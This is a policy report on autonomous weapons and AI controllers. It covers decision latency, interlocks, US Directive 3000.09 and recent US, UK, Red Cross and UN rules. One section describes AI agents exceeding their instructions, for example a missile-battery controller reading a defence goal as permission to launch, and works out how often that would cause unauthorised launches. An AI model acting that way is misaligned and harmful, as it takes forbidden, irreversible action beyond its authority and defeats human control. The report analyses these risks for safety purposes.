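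Reasoning can improve a model's answer but make it arrive too late to use. In an experiment with a 2.1-second deadline, *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that about 97% of answers given without reasoning arrived on time. The largest gains came from answers with more than 400 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, all of which were late. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) suggests training models to weigh the benefit of more thought against the risk of acting too late, as a good Tetris player does when a piece nears the bottom.

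*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that models in timed negotiations often failed to reach a deal in time when the time limit was stated only once. They succeeded more often when every turn included a reminder that the deadline was approaching, and this worked even better than an exact countdown. So a model may react strongly to words about urgency while keeping poor track of time. An operator who adds "urgent" to every message could make a model more willing to act without making it any faster.

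*USS Gravely*'s Phalanx had five or six seconds left when it fired. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), an agent running GPT-6 Sol took a median of more than five seconds per decision in a shooting game and killed fewer than one enemy every two games. A system that combined a small language model with written rules did much better. The model picked a target about once a second, the rules aimed and fired, and every shot hit. The skill came from the rules, so the result supports keeping language models out of the last few seconds.

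That limit applies to models that reason in words. A small classifier can label a radar track in a fraction of a second. Language models are also getting faster, so an owner would need to measure the delay again with each new model, on the weapon's own computer.

### When the controller exceeds its instructions

The simulated leaders could start a nuclear war by choosing that option from a list. Language models in military use are generally used for much narrower tasks. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), developers are building, testing or selling AI agents that combine data from many sources and help manage a battle. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) expects AI to play a part in combat decisions well below the nuclear level.

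An agent that only merges radar reports cannot choose to invade, but it can make a false track look real. The wargames do not show whether a deadline would change how it merges the reports. The models tested are also no longer current, since OpenAI's GPT-6 models were in use by September 2026. Newer models might be more or less restrained, and finding out would require new tests. Models probably still need to be tested under the deadlines, goals and wording they will meet in service, because each of these was associated with large changes in behaviour in at least one study.

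AI agents already in use have sometimes exceeded their instructions. An agent that did this while controlling a weapon could activate it without authorisation. If an agent needs the launch codes to manage a missile battery, only its instructions stop it from ordering a launch as well as preparing one. It might interpret "keep the battery able to defend the base" as permission to fire.

Even a low rate of such mistakes could lead to repeated unauthorized launches across a large force. Suppose the agent controlling a battery carries out 1,000 tasks a day and exceeds its instructions in 1 of every 100,000, or about once every 100 days. If 1 in 100 of those cases led to a launch, the battery would fire without authority about once every 27 years. A force of 100 such batteries would do so about once every 100 days.

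An interlock that the agent cannot open would prevent these launches. For nuclear weapons, the LessWrong essay instead proposes letting AI systems veto an escalation but never begin one. Such a system could not launch without authority, but it could wrongly block a valid order, so the crew of a ship under missile attack would need a quick way to overrule it.

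## What current rules set as the default

Governments' published rules show some of the choices they have already made about speed and safety. The rules cover in detail who must approve a new weapon before it enters service, but contain much less about which readiness state it should wait in or how long a person should have before it fires.

### What the US directive requires

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition even though its crew can override it. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it would not apply to a separate AI model that just advises a commander, however much the commander relies on it.

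The directive's best-known rule requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. This does not require a human in the loop. A captain who studies the traffic around a ship and then switches its gun to automatic has exercised judgment, perhaps enough to comply. Because the directive does not define "appropriate", the rule can cover both a six-second engagement and a two-hour patrol, but a violation would be hard to prove.

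A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. The time limit restricts how long the weapon may keep attacking, but it does not guarantee anyone time to check a target.

Limiting the search time can still reduce the risk considerably. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object about once in every 100 hours of searching. A two-hour search then carries about a 2% risk of a mistaken attack, and a 15-minute search about 0.25%. The directive leaves the choice of search time to the commander.

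No separate rule covers a weapon that loses contact with its operator. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers must make failures rare and limit their consequences. If an autonomous weapon has lost contact when it reaches its time limit, it must stop, because it cannot request more input. Until then, it is apparently allowed to keep choosing new targets, which Scharre would call "fail-deadly".

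Under the directive, developers must minimise failures, which means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean never engaging a target. This is the always/never requirement without a numerical limit like the one-in-a-billion limit for warheads. The directive contains no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but requires the Pentagon's research office to oversee the setting of them.

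The directive requires cybersecurity and tamper protection to prevent unauthorised activation, in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. These measures keep outsiders away from the controls but do less to stop an AI controller that already has permission to fire and misinterprets its instructions. The directive does not specifically require an interlock that the weapon's own software cannot override.

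Its rules on deactivation are firmer. The operator's display must show the weapon's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform. If the Patriot display had met that standard in 2003, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready might have known that the battery would then fire. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. By definition, a supervised autonomous weapon must let its operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is difficult with a gun that needs only a few seconds to do its damage.

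The directive comes closest to addressing readiness in its section on testing. After a software change, testers must identify any new "operating states", and the Pentagon's head of operational testing can order further tests of each one. A change to the "state transition matrix", a table of the weapon's possible moves between states, may require new tests of the whole system.

Suppose an update lets a launcher go straight from standby to armed. The states are unchanged, but the launcher can now skip a barrier, and the table would show this. A developer who follows the rule closely should therefore know every path that leads to firing. But the directive does not require the weapon to return to its safest state.

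### Who has to approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. If developers later make a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, the weapon may need both approvals again.

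Semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need this review. The computer may find targets, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as a person picks the particular targets. The category also includes missiles that find their target after launch, if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to see only the chosen target. Taiwan's accidental launch in 2016 showed the danger of firing such a missile when nobody has chosen a target, because the missile's radar found a fishing boat.

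Automatic defences are also exempt if they protect crewed ships, bases or deployed unmanned vehicles from attacks that leave very little time to respond or involve many weapons at once. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select only equipment as targets, not people. Phalanx and Patriot are examples.

Officials would complete the review long before any attack, so it would not delay firing. The need for speed therefore does not justify the exemption, even though the exemption covers the engagements in which delay is most dangerous. Armed forces' decades of experience with these defences are a better reason, but that reason does not apply to a new defence that relies on a trained model, which could still qualify.

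Patriot's record also suggests that supervised defences deserve careful review, since crews were guarding against missiles when they shot down the Tornado and the F-18 in 2003. Both aircraft had people inside, although they counted as "equipment". Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment.

The 2023 text also exempts networked weapons from senior review when they are some distance from the base they defend. Their supervisors might not be able to walk over and disable a faulty launcher. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

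Outsiders cannot tell whether the review makes weapons safer. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Congressional Research Service report found no weapon known to have gone through the review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023, a Pentagon official would not tell campaigners whether any had. Developers may have avoided building weapons that needed the review, relied on the exemptions, or had weapons reviewed in secret.

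### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to US policy. Officials may have issued a revision without announcing it, as they did with new targeting doctrine in April.

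It is also unclear what the revision would change. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum's wider aim is to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping systems robust and controllable. In a June letter about the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption with protection against enemies who might manipulate a weapon into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. His question also applies to readiness, because an enemy who can trick a weapon into firing has more opportunities to do so the longer the weapon stays armed.

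The memorandum also requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system or prevent its use, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. This serves the "always" half of the always/never requirement, because a supplier could not turn off a weapon during a war. It also means that a supplier who discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the military to stop the weapon.

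### Fielding faster and firing faster

A government can make its defences faster by getting weapons to its forces sooner, which saves weeks or months, or by letting each weapon fire sooner, which saves seconds and may remove a human check. Recent American policy has pushed for both, but much harder for faster delivery.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 was mostly about adoption. In it, the Pentagon argued that the risk of moving too slowly was greater than the risk from AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The department was unusually open about which error it fears more, but it did not quantify either risk.

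The April 2026 targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces choose what to attack, is more about firing. Bloomberg obtained the unpublished text and described it in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine says that current practice keeps a human in the loop, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but provides none.

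This forecast does not by itself authorise any weapon to fire, but if it comes true, many operators will move from approving shots to vetoing them. Hawley's criticism of relying on human monitors for Patriot would then apply to these operators too, so a promise of "human monitoring" means little until someone decides how long the monitor will have to step in and what they need to know.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Phalanx and Patriot, which this report also covers, can fire without human approval in automatic mode, so the statement may be true of the department's newer AI tools but not of every US weapon. The Pentagon could also change the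 practice the official described without breaking its own directive, which permits autonomous weapons that pass the review.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September covers the fielding of defences for US bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic sites. Officials who review requests for these defences must treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Under a corrected version dated 5 November, they must record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

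ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* also reports that lawyers should now finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

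The department said the memorandum does not change the existing rules on using these weapons. An operator who had ten seconds to identify a drone before September still has ten seconds. The memorandum could still reduce safety if weapons enter service with faults that a longer review would have found.

Counting delay as a risk is reasonable. Suppose a base expects one harmful drone attack a year that a new weapon would stop. A 90-day review then lets through about a quarter of an attack on average. If the review has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing an accident as bad as the attack, it allows more harm than it prevents. If the accident would be ten times as bad, for example because the base is near a civilian airport, the review prevents much more harm than it allows. An official who has to explain only refusals has a reason to count losses from delay more carefully than losses from accidents.

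The memorandum also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. This saves time when a second review would only repeat the first, but a weapon's surroundings can change while its hardware stays the same. The limit should do little harm if reviewers count a move from an empty desert range to a base under a flight path as a material change, but otherwise they may miss the main danger.

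The memorandum rightly counts delivering a weapon as success only if trained people can use it lawfully and safely. Hawley made much the same point about Patriot.

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes deadlines for building the organisation, which do not directly affect how quickly any weapon may fire.

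### British policy

Britain's 2022 policy requires appropriate human involvement, given the circumstances, in selecting and attacking targets. Like the American phrase about human judgment, this does not specify how much involvement is required. In May 2026, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the loop when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Carns saw no conflict with official policy. On a literal reading he was right, since one could argue that the appropriate amount of involvement in a very fast attack is close to none.

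British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes British policy more strictly, as "meaningful human control", and adds that Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human intervention. Campaigners prefer that phrase because it implies that the person must be able to affect the outcome. If the government's own phrase refers only to appropriate involvement, the briefing overstates how strict the policy is.

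Britain is also building a "digital targeting web" to connect its sensors, commanders and weapons. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a warship detects drones approaching an island base and destroys some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. People still approve the jet's attack, but the steps before their approval are faster. As with nuclear warning, the time saved could give them longer to decide, or they could simply have to decide sooner.

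The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* tells suppliers to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for operations at machine speed. This is a kind of default, but it applies to the flow of information rather than the state of a launcher. The book also asks for records that nobody can alter. Such records cannot stop a missile, but they would help investigators determine whether a person or a computer had made a mistake, which has been difficult in several friendly-fire cases.

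### The Red Cross and the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ban would cover weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has proposed since 2021 that governments limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate them in time.

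A ban on unpredictable weapons would probably most affect those that rely on trained models, because their mistakes are harder to foresee. Governments would have to agree on how much unpredictability to allow. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles would have a good chance of remaining legal. The American directive also has looser rules for weapons that target equipment, so the two positions are closer on defences like Phalanx than on most other weapons.

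"Timely" deactivation requires more than a stop button. If a supervisor typically needs 20 seconds to recognise a fault, a weapon that can do all its damage in five seconds would not meet the requirement, even with a working button. Its owner could meet it by limiting the weapon to a short burst before a person has to approve more. The Red Cross has not set a number of seconds, and a treaty would need a way to decide what counts as timely for each kind of weapon.

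On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the countries settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

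Under the convention, any single country can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, notes that this tends to produce the weakest terms that everyone can accept. A detailed rule on readiness states would be especially hard to agree on this way and, like the promises about nuclear weapons, hard to verify. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

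### The missing default

None of these rules or proposals is known to set a default readiness state or a minimum time for a person to decide. They differ in how they handle deactivation and in what else they would set.

| Rule or proposal | Way to deactivate the weapon | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Operators must have clear procedures | Time and area, which the commander chooses |
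| US counter-drone memorandum | Leaves existing rules on use unchanged | Deadlines for officials who approve weapons |
| British policy of 2022 | General principle only | Human involvement that suits the circumstances |
| Red Cross proposal | Supervisors must be able to act in time | Bans on unpredictable weapons and on targeting people |
| UN decision of November 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |

It makes sense to leave numbers out of a general policy because no single minimum time would suit both a ship's gun and a patrolling drone. This is why the American proposal for a five-second minimum needed an exemption and a waiver. The nuclear powers' promises of human control do not specify a decision time either.

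The defaults are therefore set in lower-level documents, such as the safety rules for each weapon, the rules of engagement and a commander's standing orders. Armed forces keep many of these secret, and a commander can change some of them immediately. But a government can set a clear default. After the Saratoga accident, for example, the US Navy ordered crews to keep Sea Sparrow disabled, but let commanders depart from the order for self-defence.
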